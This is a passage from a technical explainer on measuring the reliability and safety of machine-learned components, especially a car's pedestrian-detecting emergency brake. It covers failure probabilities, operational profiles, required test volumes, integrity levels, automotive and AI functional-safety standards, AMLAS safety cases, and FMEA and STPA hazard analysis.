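An electronic control unit that fails once in 100,000 hours on average has a failure rate of $\lambda = 0.00001$ per hour. Its chance of surviving 5,000 hours of driving is $e^{-0.05}$, or about 95%.

Some systems act only when called on, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. For these, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) suggests the probability of failure on demand as the measure of dependability. It suggests availability for an airline reservation system, because the loss depends on how long the system is down. For flight controls, a failure rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour, because dangerous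 failures are most likely at take-off and landing.

The emergency brake needs two measures of reliability. Missed pedestrians should be measured by the probability of failure on demand, where a demand occurs when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. Braking without cause can happen at any time, even on an empty road, so it should be measured as a rate per hour or per kilometre.

### Random and systematic failure

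A random failure comes from chance physical breakdown, as when radiation damages a chip. A systematic failure comes from a flaw in the design and recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it recur. Khlaaf's example is a program in which two processes wrongly access a shared variable at the same time. Replacing the computer would not help, because the new one would run the same program.

Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. Butler and Finelli grant in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software reliability is in this sense meaningless, since a program either meets its specification or does not. But a program's inputs come from the outside world at random, so its failures also occur at random.

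A detector with fixed parameters also fails unpredictably, because nobody knows when it will receive an image that it gets wrong. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) defines a model's failure probability as the total probability of all the inputs it gets wrong. For a yes-or-no classifier, Pai proves that this equals the generalisation error, the expected share of wrong answers on new inputs. Developers therefore already estimate a kind of reliability when they test a model on held-out data, provided the data resemble actual use.

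Khlaaf argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help find the design problems that cause systematic failures. She is right about finding design problems, because a pedestrian detector's failure probability of one in 1,000 does not show which pedestrians it misses. Whether measurement is feasible depends on how low the probability has to be. Civil aviation has long avoided this question. According to Pai, its guidelines deliberately set no failure probabilities for software and instead require more rigorous development where failures would be more severe. Some regulatory publications now propose linking numerical safety targets to the performance of learned components.

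Language models add another source of chance, because the same request can get different answers. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it. They attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding and the load on the vendor's servers. Such a failure is random even for a fixed input, although no part has broken.

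### The operational profile

An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. The overall failure probability is the average of the failure probabilities for each kind of input, weighted by these frequencies.

Suppose the car maker greatly improves its detector, so that it now misses one pedestrian in 10,000 by day and one in 100 at night. The overall error rate depends on how much driving happens at night:

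$$\text{10\% at night: } 0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.00109$$

$$\text{50\% at night: } 0.5 \times 0.0001 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.00505$$

The error rate rises more than fourfold even though the component hasn't changed. Even with 10% night driving, about 92% of the misses happen at night, so further work on daytime images would barely improve reliability.

The simulated detector that Yang and Wang tested failed in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios but was 99% reliable in ordinary ones. Neither figure measures its reliability on the road, because the developers designed the difficult scenarios to expose weaknesses, and nobody knows how often drivers would encounter them.

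Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment. In 1993 they knew of no way to use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. The day-and-night calculation predicts reliability in a new environment, but only because the car maker has measured the two error rates separately and assumes that they stay the same. If new customers drive on unlit country roads instead of city streets, the night-time rate itself will change.

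Operational profiles still apply to learned components, but they are harder to write. The author of a payroll program can list the kinds of transaction it handles. Images from a car's camera hardly ever repeat exactly, so the car maker has to group them by features such as lighting and weather, and may overlook a feature that matters. Profiles also go out of date, so Pai ties a failure probability to a period over which the inputs should remain stable.

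### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the car maker wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the brake fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. If the true failure probability is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ independent demands without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The test must be long enough that a brake exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

$$(1 - 0.0001)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 30{,}000$$

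In general, the test needs about $3/p$ failure-free demands. If one failure occurs, the car maker needs about 47,000 demands in total to make the same claim. The brake also has to be much more reliable than the claim states to have a good chance of passing. Even a brake that fails only once in 100,000 demands has about a 26% chance of failing at least once during the test.

Small tests support only weak claims. Yang and Wang's monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but they calculate that its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

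The 30,000 demands must be independent and come from real use. A camera that takes 30 images a second records 30,000 images in less than 17 minutes, but many of them show the same person in the same light. If drivers have one pedestrian emergency every 100,000 km, it takes 3 billion km of driving to collect 30,000 emergencies. A million cars that each drive 10,000 km a year would cover that distance in under four months, but the car maker would have to sell the cars before it had the evidence. It could stage emergencies much faster on a test track, but its engineers would then choose the operational profile instead of taking it from real use.

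Someone also has to establish the correct answer for each demand. After retraining, the count should normally start again, because the old results belong to different parameters. Littlewood and Strigini argue similarly that a bad repair can make a program worse without limit, so high confidence in the repair requires a long period of failure-free operation. Their argument applies even more strongly to retraining.

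### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

For civil aircraft, a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

They ask what an observer with no prior knowledge of a program can conclude after watching it run for $t_0$ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours is

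$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After running for 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of completing another 1,000. An observer must watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before estimating an even chance that it will run for another billion.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in the same year. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

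Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed tests of a command-and-control system in which total testing time increased nearly twelvefold while the average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for one experimental program and found that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear.

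Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence other than testing. On their model, a development method that has succeeded in ten out of ten projects still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing on the next. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. They concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to support claims of ultra-high reliability. Proofs seem even less likely to help show that a pedestrian detector is reliable, because nobody has a complete formal description of a pedestrian. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, yet recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

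These arguments apply unchanged to learned components, but they do not rule out every useful claim. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could verify it in 16 days. Rare demands also help with the emergency brake. With one emergency every 100,000 km, a failure probability of one in 10,000 per demand means one missed pedestrian per billion kilometres. They do not help with false activations, because the car has to avoid braking without cause on every kilometre. To claim fewer than one false activation per billion kilometres, the car maker would need about 3 billion km of driving without one.

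### Combining several images

A system can be more reliable than its detector if it combines the detector's results from several images. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A learned detector examines 12 images, and the system confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six. The safety target allows the system to miss a sign in two out of 10,000 taxi operations.

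If misses in different images are independent, the system still meets the target when the detector misses the sign in up to 12.4% of images. Pai sets the limit at 10%, which gives a failure probability of about one in 20,000. Checking the detector's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points requires 26,393 independent images under Pai's cautious formula.

Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting requirements as long as engineers verify the system on real image sequences. This understates how much the assumption matters. Suppose fog covers one approach in ten, and the detector misses the sign in every foggy image but nowhere else. Its miss rate per image is still 10%, but the system now misses one sign in ten. Engineers therefore also have to test whether the whole system meets its target, which takes about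 15,000 independent approaches without a failure.

### Combining the profile with robustness

A component is robust if small changes to an input do not change its output. If a detector recognises a person in one image and in thousands of slightly altered copies, developers have some evidence of how it handles inputs they have not collected. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines such evidence with an operational profile.

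They divide all possible inputs into small cells. For each cell $i$, they estimate the probability $Op_i$ that the next input falls in it, using the density of existing data nearby. They then draw random inputs from the cell and count the wrong answers to estimate its error rate $\lambda_i$. The overall probability of a wrong answer is

$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i \, \lambda_i$$

The uncertainty of the estimates carries through the sum, so the result comes with an upper bound at a chosen level of confidence.

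Their running example has only two input values, which place each point on a square. The closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so they used cells 0.004 wide, which gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. The method relies on five assumptions:

1. The estimates of the cells' probabilities and error rates are all independent.
2. Inputs with different correct labels are always some minimum distance apart, and the existing data are enough to estimate it.
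3. The existing data are a random sample of actual use.
4. All inputs within a small enough cell have the same correct label.
5. In every cell, the component does better than random guessing.

Zhao and colleagues concede that the third assumption may fail, because developers often collect similar amounts of data for every category, however rare. The fifth seems more troubling because it is false in the cells where the detector is most dangerous. When a cell contains no data, the method takes the component's most common answer there as correct. If the detector consistently misses pedestrians in dark coats, and the data contain no images of them, the method counts those misses as correct.

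The number of cells also grows rapidly with the number of input values. At the same width, three values would need 15.6 million cells, and a camera image has thousands of values or more. Zhao and colleagues identify scale and the lack of labelled data as obstacles. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance (2021)* develops the approach further. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, call that work innovative and practical, but note that it concentrates on assurance before release and requires a lot of manual effort.

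Profiles can also guide the search for faults. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, argue that robustness tests which ignore the profile may waste effort on inputs that rarely occur. They propose looking for misclassified inputs that are likely to occur in use. This makes sense for accidental failures, but an attacker can choose a rare input.

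### Accuracy, robustness, calibration and consistency

Several other properties are easy to confuse with reliability. A component can have any of them and still be unreliable:

| Property | Meaning | How an unreliable component can have it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of correct answers on a test set | the test set has few night images, but customers drive at night |
| Robustness | small changes to the input leave the answer the same | a classifier answers "dog" to every image |
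| Calibration | stated confidence matches the share of correct answers | a detector is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence |
| Consistency | repeated runs give the same result | a detector misses the same person every time |

Accuracy is the measure closest to reliability, and it estimates reliability when the test set is a random sample of actual use. Calibration can help other parts of the system handle errors, though it does not prevent them. For this to work, confidence scores also need to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, a separate property called discrimination. A detector that always gives 50% confidence has no discrimination, so no confidence threshold for braking could separate its correct answers from its wrong ones.

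Rabanser and colleagues use the word reliability differently, for an overall score of AI agents that averages consistency, robustness and predictability (which covers calibration and discrimination). They intend this score to be independent of how often the agent succeeds. An agent that failed every task and correctly predicted each failure would get full marks for predictability and for consistency of outcomes. The separate scores are useful for diagnosing an agent's weaknesses, but the overall score does not measure the probability that the agent will do its job.

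### Measurements from 2026

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. They ran each task five times and scored the consistency of its outcomes as $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of successful runs. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.36 if four succeed.

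Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Overall reliability, as the researchers defined it, improved moderately on the customer service tasks over 24 months of releases and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. Most models performed well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when given the same instruction in different words. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

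The customer service results come from few tasks, because 24 of the original 50 contained errors and were removed. Removing them made the agents look better calibrated, since an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Each benchmark used only one design for the software around the model, and another design might give different results.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer and older models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between a model's best-case score, which allows several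 tries, and its consistent score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Some drop is inevitable, because a model with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would get four tries in a row right only 88.5% of the time. The scores also do not estimate failure rates in everyday use, because the exam's questions were not sampled from an operational profile. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong and on which a failure would look absurd. The exam is still good evidence that a high single-try score can hide inconsistent answers.

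*EarthRecord (2026)*, a study of agents that analyse changes in land from satellite images, counted how often models reached the right conclusion in three runs on 226 questions. The average in the last column follows from these counts:

| Model | Right in all three runs | Right in one or two | Always wrong | Average for a single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 | 89% |
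| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 183 | 28 | 15 | 87% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 184 | 11 | 31 | 84% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 100 | 84 | 40% |

Someone who chose between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by consistency alone would pick the less accurate model. GPT-6.1 Sol gave mixed results on fewer questions, but it was consistently wrong on twice as many, so it was right less often.

Repeating a question and taking the majority answer would help little here. Claude Opus 5.5 was right at least twice on 203 questions (90%), compared with 89% for a single run. Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem in programs that separate teams write for the same task, which tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for all of them.

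## Safety of learned components

Safety engineers start from a possible harm and work back to the errors that could cause it, because a failure rate does not show who gets hurt. This procedure applies to learned components unchanged, but the standards they follow fit less well because many of the methods in them are meant for hand-written code.

### A hazard analysis of the emergency brake

The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) defines safety, following IEC 61508, as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current state of the art. The definition sets no numerical limit, so the imaginary car maker has to choose one and justify it.

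Suppose it tolerates one serious collision per billion kilometres from each of the two hazards that Borg and colleagues identified, missing a pedestrian and braking needlessly. With some invented but plausible figures, the analysis could look like this:

| | Missed pedestrian | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | the car hits a pedestrian | a vehicle behind hits the car |
| Severity | can be fatal | can be fatal |
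| How often the situation arises | one pedestrian emergency per 100,000 km | one other object in the car's path per 1,000 km |
| Chance that nobody prevents the collision | the driver fails to brake in 1% of emergencies | the vehicle behind is too close to stop in 2% of cases |
| Tolerable risk | one collision per billion km | one collision per billion km |
| Safety requirement | miss at most one pedestrian in 100 | mistake at most one object in 20,000 for a pedestrian |

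The requirements follow from the rows above them. If $p$ is the chance of missing a pedestrian and $q$ the chance of braking for another object, then

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 0.01 \times p \le \frac{1}{10^9} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \le 0.01$$

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 0.02 \times q \le \frac{1}{10^9} \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \le 0.00005$$

The limit on needless braking is 200 times stricter, mainly because the car passes far more cones and parked cars than pedestrians in danger. The hazards also differ morally. Needless braking endangers people who would otherwise have been safe, while a pedestrian whom the detector misses is no worse off than in front of a car without automatic emergency braking, as long as the driver pays the same attention.

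The calculation assumes that the driver and the detector fail independently, which is wrong if darkness affects both. Suppose the detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night, and one emergency in ten happens at night. Its average miss rate is 0.95%, within the limit. But if half of the emergencies in which the driver fails to brake happen at night, the detector misses 2.75% of the pedestrians in those emergencies. There are then nearly three times as many collisions as the car maker wanted to tolerate. The requirement should therefore limit the miss rate among pedestrians for whom the driver fails to brake, which is harder to test than the ordinary miss rate.

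Borg and colleagues wrote their requirements without a tolerable collision rate. They allowed false positives in at most 0.1% of images, for example, and required that in 99% of five-image sequences the detector miss a pedestrian no more than once. They took or adapted most of these limits from earlier research. Pai starts from the harm instead. In the aircraft example, failing to warn pilots about a no-entry sign counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance tolerates once per 1,000 flight hours. Engineers allocated part of that rate to missed signs, four in 10,000 flights, and halved it to get a limit per sign, assuming that an average flight passes two. This is the better method, although its result depends on the severity rating, and the failure is rated minor only because pilots are also looking for the signs.

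If the detector cannot meet its limit, the car maker has other options. IEC 61508 ranks safer design first (such as a lower top speed), protective devices second, and information for users last. The emergency brake is a protective device, and a warning about fog in the manual is information for users, the weakest of the three.

### Integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) states how dependable a safety function has to be. IEC 61508 has four levels, with separate scales for functions that act rarely and those that act often or all the time:

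| Level | Failures on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

The 1% limit on missed pedestrians lies on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. For hardware, engineers can calculate whether a design meets such a target from the failure rates of its parts. Software failures are systematic, so developers instead use more rigorous methods at higher SILs. Khlaaf explains that this rigour is meant to reduce the probability of failure. It does not measure that probability, so a team could follow every method for SIL 3 without knowing whether its program fails once in 1,000 demands.

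ISO 26262 adapts this idea to cars. Engineers rate each hazardous event by severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and controllability (up to 3, where 3 means few drivers could prevent the harm). Exposure is how often the dangerous situation arises, not how often the software fails. The standard uses a lookup table to convert the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), but adding them gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower sums require only ordinary quality management.

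With the figures above, needless braking gets 3 for severity, 3 for exposure and 3 for controllability, which makes it ASIL C. A missed pedestrian also gets 3 for severity, but only 1 for exposure, because an average driver has such an emergency only once in ten years, and 1 for controllability, because the driver nearly always brakes in time. It therefore needs only quality management. The rating is this low because the analysis treats the driver as the main safeguard, even though the system's purpose is to avoid hitting pedestrians.

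Drivers may stop being a good safeguard. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki warned that drivers who overestimate an automated system can become complacent and lose skill. If drivers braked in time in only 95 of 100 emergencies, the acceptable miss rate would fall from 1% to 0.2%. Controllability would change from 1 to 2, but the sum would be 6 and the integrity level would stay the same, so integrity levels are too coarse to replace the calculation.

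The emergency brake also lacks a safe state, which many safety functions have. A reactor, for example, can shut down when its sensors disagree. If the car maker switches off the brake whenever the detector is uncertain, the car may hit a pedestrian, but if the car brakes whenever the detector is uncertain, a lorry may hit it. Yang and Wang suggest several responses for when their monitor finds a problem, including a controlled stop, a simpler backup system, or driving more slowly with a warning to the driver. Slowing down seems best here, since it makes both kinds of collision less severe.

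### Grading software by its degree of control

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard, MIL-STD-882E, avoids failure probabilities for software. Engineers combine the severity of the possible accident with the degree of control that the software has over it. The result is a criticality index, where 1 requires the most work:

| Software's degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
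|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nobody can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: a person or an independent safeguard has time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: something else must complete the command, and there are several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: the software only informs decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

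Needless braking counts as autonomous because nobody can stop it in time. Failing to detect a pedestrian is probably semi-autonomous, since the driver can still brake. Both failures can kill, so they get index 1, which requires the development team to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to carry out in-depth safety tests.

The team can do all of this for the handwritten code, but reading the detector's parameters reveals very little. The standard sensibly requires a team that leaves required work unfinished to record a high risk. The programme's manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal acceptance of that risk. The car maker could also give the detector less control, for example by requiring a second, independent sensor to confirm each pedestrian before the car brakes hard. That might reduce the index for needless braking to 2, but the car would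 miss more pedestrians.

For a component with no known failure rate, the degree of control is the better starting point. Engineers can assess it before anyone trains a model, and using it encourages them to limit the damage a bad model can do. But it doesn't show whether the finished car is safe enough, so they still need to measure failure rates where the limits on those rates are modest. About 300 independent emergencies without a miss would support the 1% limit on misses at 95% confidence. Supporting the limit on needless braking would take about 60,000 harmless objects without a mistake, or 60 million km of driving. A fleet of 6,000 cars that record the detector's decisions without acting on them could cover that distance in a year.

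A general language model has no fixed set of uses, so its failure rate is undefined as well as unknown. Its makers often publish benchmark scores instead. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass rates. Just 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

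Yu and colleagues suggest estimating exposure by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in practice. Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, an older model that refused 98% of requests in a self-harm category and 85% in a sexual content category. They report a result of about 0.12% for sexual content, but their inputs give 0.9%, and the figure for violence also seems wrong. The corrected results still support their point, because unrefused requests for sexual content would be about 800 times as common as those about self-harm, although the refusal rates look fairly similar. The method estimates only exposure, so somebody still has to judge how much harm each answer does.

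### Which methods in ISO 26262 still apply

In 2017, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki reviewed each method in the software part of ISO 26262. That part specified 75 techniques, and how strongly it recommended each one depended on the ASIL. For example, a component at ASIL C should reduce its service gradually when something fails, and one at ASIL D should also have an independent parallel component.

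In one assessment, the 34 techniques for single software units fell into three groups. Some apply directly to learned components, usually because they treat the component as a closed box. Testing with extreme input values is an example. Fault injection also applies directly, since a tester can break connections in a neural network to see what happens. Others need adapting, such as a walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together. About 40% do not apply at all, such as a rule against using one variable name for several purposes, which is meaningless for a network's parameters.

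Many highly recommended techniques still applied, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where the danger is smaller. This is a serious problem for the detector because needless braking has a high ASIL. However, the result depends on one team's classification of the 2011 edition.

Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard state the intent of each technique. For example, the rule about variable names exists to help people understand a program and notice mistakes, so a standard could require accepted ways of making a component clearer. They also advised against encouraging the use of a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, because nobody could then assess the parts separately. Salay and Czarnecki continued this work in 2018 by adapting the software requirements one at a time and proposing new ones where they found gaps.

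### How newer standards extend the old ones

ISO 21448, rather than ISO 26262, applies when a detector works as designed but still misses a person in fog. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes attacks.

Under ISO 21448, the car maker first looks for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as fog or pedestrians in dark coats. If the risk is unreasonable, the car maker changes the system or restricts where it works. It then tests the system in the known dangerous situations and runs further tests to find unknown ones, adding any it finds to the known list. Finally, it estimates how likely drivers are to encounter dangerous situations that nobody has found. This step is the hardest to justify, because testers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong places.

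TR 5469 covers AI in any safety-related electronic system. According to ISO/IEC, mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid it. The report classifies AI by two questions. Its usage levels describe how the AI can affect safety:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | part of the safety function while it runs | the pedestrian detector |
| B | used only to develop the safety function | a language model that helps write the braking code |
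| C | outside the safety function, but can affect safety indirectly | a route planner that sends cars past a school at closing time |
| D | outside the safety function and isolated from it | a music recommender |

Levels A and B are each subdivided by whether the AI can make decisions automatically. The technology classes describe how well existing methods work. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but other methods can provide the necessary properties. No adequate methods are known for Class III. The detector probably belongs in Class II, though that depends on whether assessors accept statistical tests in place of code reviews. Like the military grid, the two scales account for the degree of influence, but unlike the grid, they also account for whether anyone knows how to check the technology.

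For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 extends both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) notes that the standard defines an AI system narrowly, as an item or element that uses one or more AI models. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) recommends first deciding which parts of a product remain under ISO 26262. The car maker would keep the time-to-collision code under ISO 26262 and apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the detector. The paper's own example, a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge, did not need ISO 21448 because it has no complex sensors.

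According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), PAS 8800 recommends basing AI safety requirements on sources that include the usual functional and safety requirements, a definition of the possible inputs, and the weaknesses that engineers discover during operation. A requirement for the detector could therefore change after the car is on sale, for example when electric scooters become common.

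Researchers largely agree on PAS 8800's value but still find gaps in it. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, yet concludes that existing standards do not fully cover the limitations of deep neural networks. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines language models in vehicles. It finds the solutions in PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for value alignment (making a model's behaviour fit human values) and for slow responses, where even a correct answer can arrive too late to be useful.

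These documents also differ in status:

| Document | Type | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | international standard | second edition, from 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | international standard | published in 2022 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | technical report, without requirements | published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | technical specification in three parts | Part 3 a committee draft in April |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | publicly available specification | published in 2024 |
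| AMLAS | guidance from the University of York | published in 2021, with a 2025 adaptation |

Recent research still relies on the published editions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 as its baseline, and *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 and the 2024 edition of PAS 8800.

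According to the certification company Nemko, TR 5469 lays the foundation for its successor, TS 22440. Part 1 of TS 22440 will contain requirements for use with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. These requirements matter most to developers, because a technical report such as TR 5469 can only inform them. Part 2 provides guidance, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from the British standards body BSI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains examples, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

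### Building a safety case with AMLAS

Standards such as ISO 21448 state what a company must show, but leave it to find the evidence. The company usually presents this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method for building the part of that argument which concerns a learned component. It has six stages:

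1. Define the component's role and the safety requirements it must meet.
2. Translate these into requirements for the model, such as a maximum miss rate.
3. Specify and collect the data.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Verify it on data that had no influence on training.
6. Integrate it into the system and test the whole.

Each stage produces part of the argument, and the process requires 34 documents and other items. Teams often have to return to an earlier stage, for example when verification shows that the data don't include a certain type of pedestrian.

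Borg and colleagues carried out the whole process for their simulated brake, but only for a very narrow operating domain (the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work). The domain was a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, standing or walking upright. The safety case was still large, and a real car would need a far wider domain and much more evidence.

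Borg and colleagues also tested needless braking much less than braking for pedestrians, although drivers cannot counteract it. They generated thousands of scenarios with pedestrians but only 100 with other objects, all of them simple shapes such as cubes and cones. They acknowledge that using a simulator particularly limits the validity of these negative examples. Their simulations also excluded other traffic, including the vehicle behind, which is the most likely cause of harm from needless braking.

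Chen and colleagues criticise AMLAS for relying on manual work and concentrating on the period before release. AMLAS also does not directly fit reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for this purpose. Because a reinforcement learning model generates its own experience, the adapted method's third stage produces plans for training, testing and verification instead of fixed data sets. The four data properties still apply: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For instance, a simulator has to imitate the real world accurately and cover the whole operating domain.

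### FMEA and STPA

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a system piece by piece. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe the steps. Analysts list the functions of a component or the steps of a process, and identify how each could go wrong. They rate the severity of the effect ($S$), the likelihood of the cause ($O$) and the difficulty of detecting the failure ($D$) from 1 to 10, and multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number:

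$$RPN = S \times O \times D$$

They then decide what to do about the failures with the highest numbers. Rismani and colleagues describe the third scale as running from least to most likely to be detected, but it must run from most to least likely for a higher product to mean a higher risk.

Suppose the car maker analyses how it makes the detector. In the labelling step, an annotator could overlook a person half hidden by a van. The severity is 10, the likelihood 4 and the difficulty of detection 7, which multiply to 280. A detector that restarts while the car is moving might score 8, 2 and 2, which multiply to 32. The last score is low because the braking code would register the failure at once. The car maker would therefore improve its label checks first.

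System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the losses that people want to avoid, such as a death. Analysts draw the whole system as a set of control loops, in which each controller sends commands and receives feedback. The emergency brake's diagram would include the driver and the engineers who retrain the detector. They then examine how each command could be unsafe:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
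|---|---|
| Missing | a child runs into the road and the brakes stay off |
| Given when it causes danger | the car brakes for a cone with a lorry close behind |
| Too early or too late | the detector takes a second too long to respond |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | the car releases the brakes when a van briefly hides the child |

Finally, they look for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command. For example, the driver might have started reading messages because the car has braked well for months, and the detector then has to work in fog. No component has broken or behaved unusually, so FMEA could easily overlook the danger. STPA doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so the car maker would still need to decide which ones to deal with first.

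### Khlaaf's critique

In a position paper written in March 2023 and posted on arXiv in June 2026, Khlaaf objects to using FMEA and similar hardware methods on AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers developed these methods for parts that break at random, with known failure rates.
2. Software fails because of its design, and dangerous behaviour often comes from interactions between parts.
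3. Safety standards therefore require rigorous software development, on the assumption that design and implementation determine what a program does.
4. The design of a learned model determines only how it learns, not what it learns, so rigorous development gives much less assurance.
5. Assessors consequently need to examine the behaviour of the whole system under stated conditions of use.

The fourth step is the strongest, because two detectors with identical code can behave differently if one learned from pictures of a sunny city and the other from pictures of a rainy one. The first step is less convincing as an objection to FMEA. Analysts can estimate the ratings that FMEA needs, and they can apply it to the steps of a process as well as to parts. ISO/IEC TR 5469 includes a version of FMEA for the training process. Khlaaf seems right that listing the failures of individual neurons would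 be pointless, but analysts could still list the ways that labelling can go wrong.

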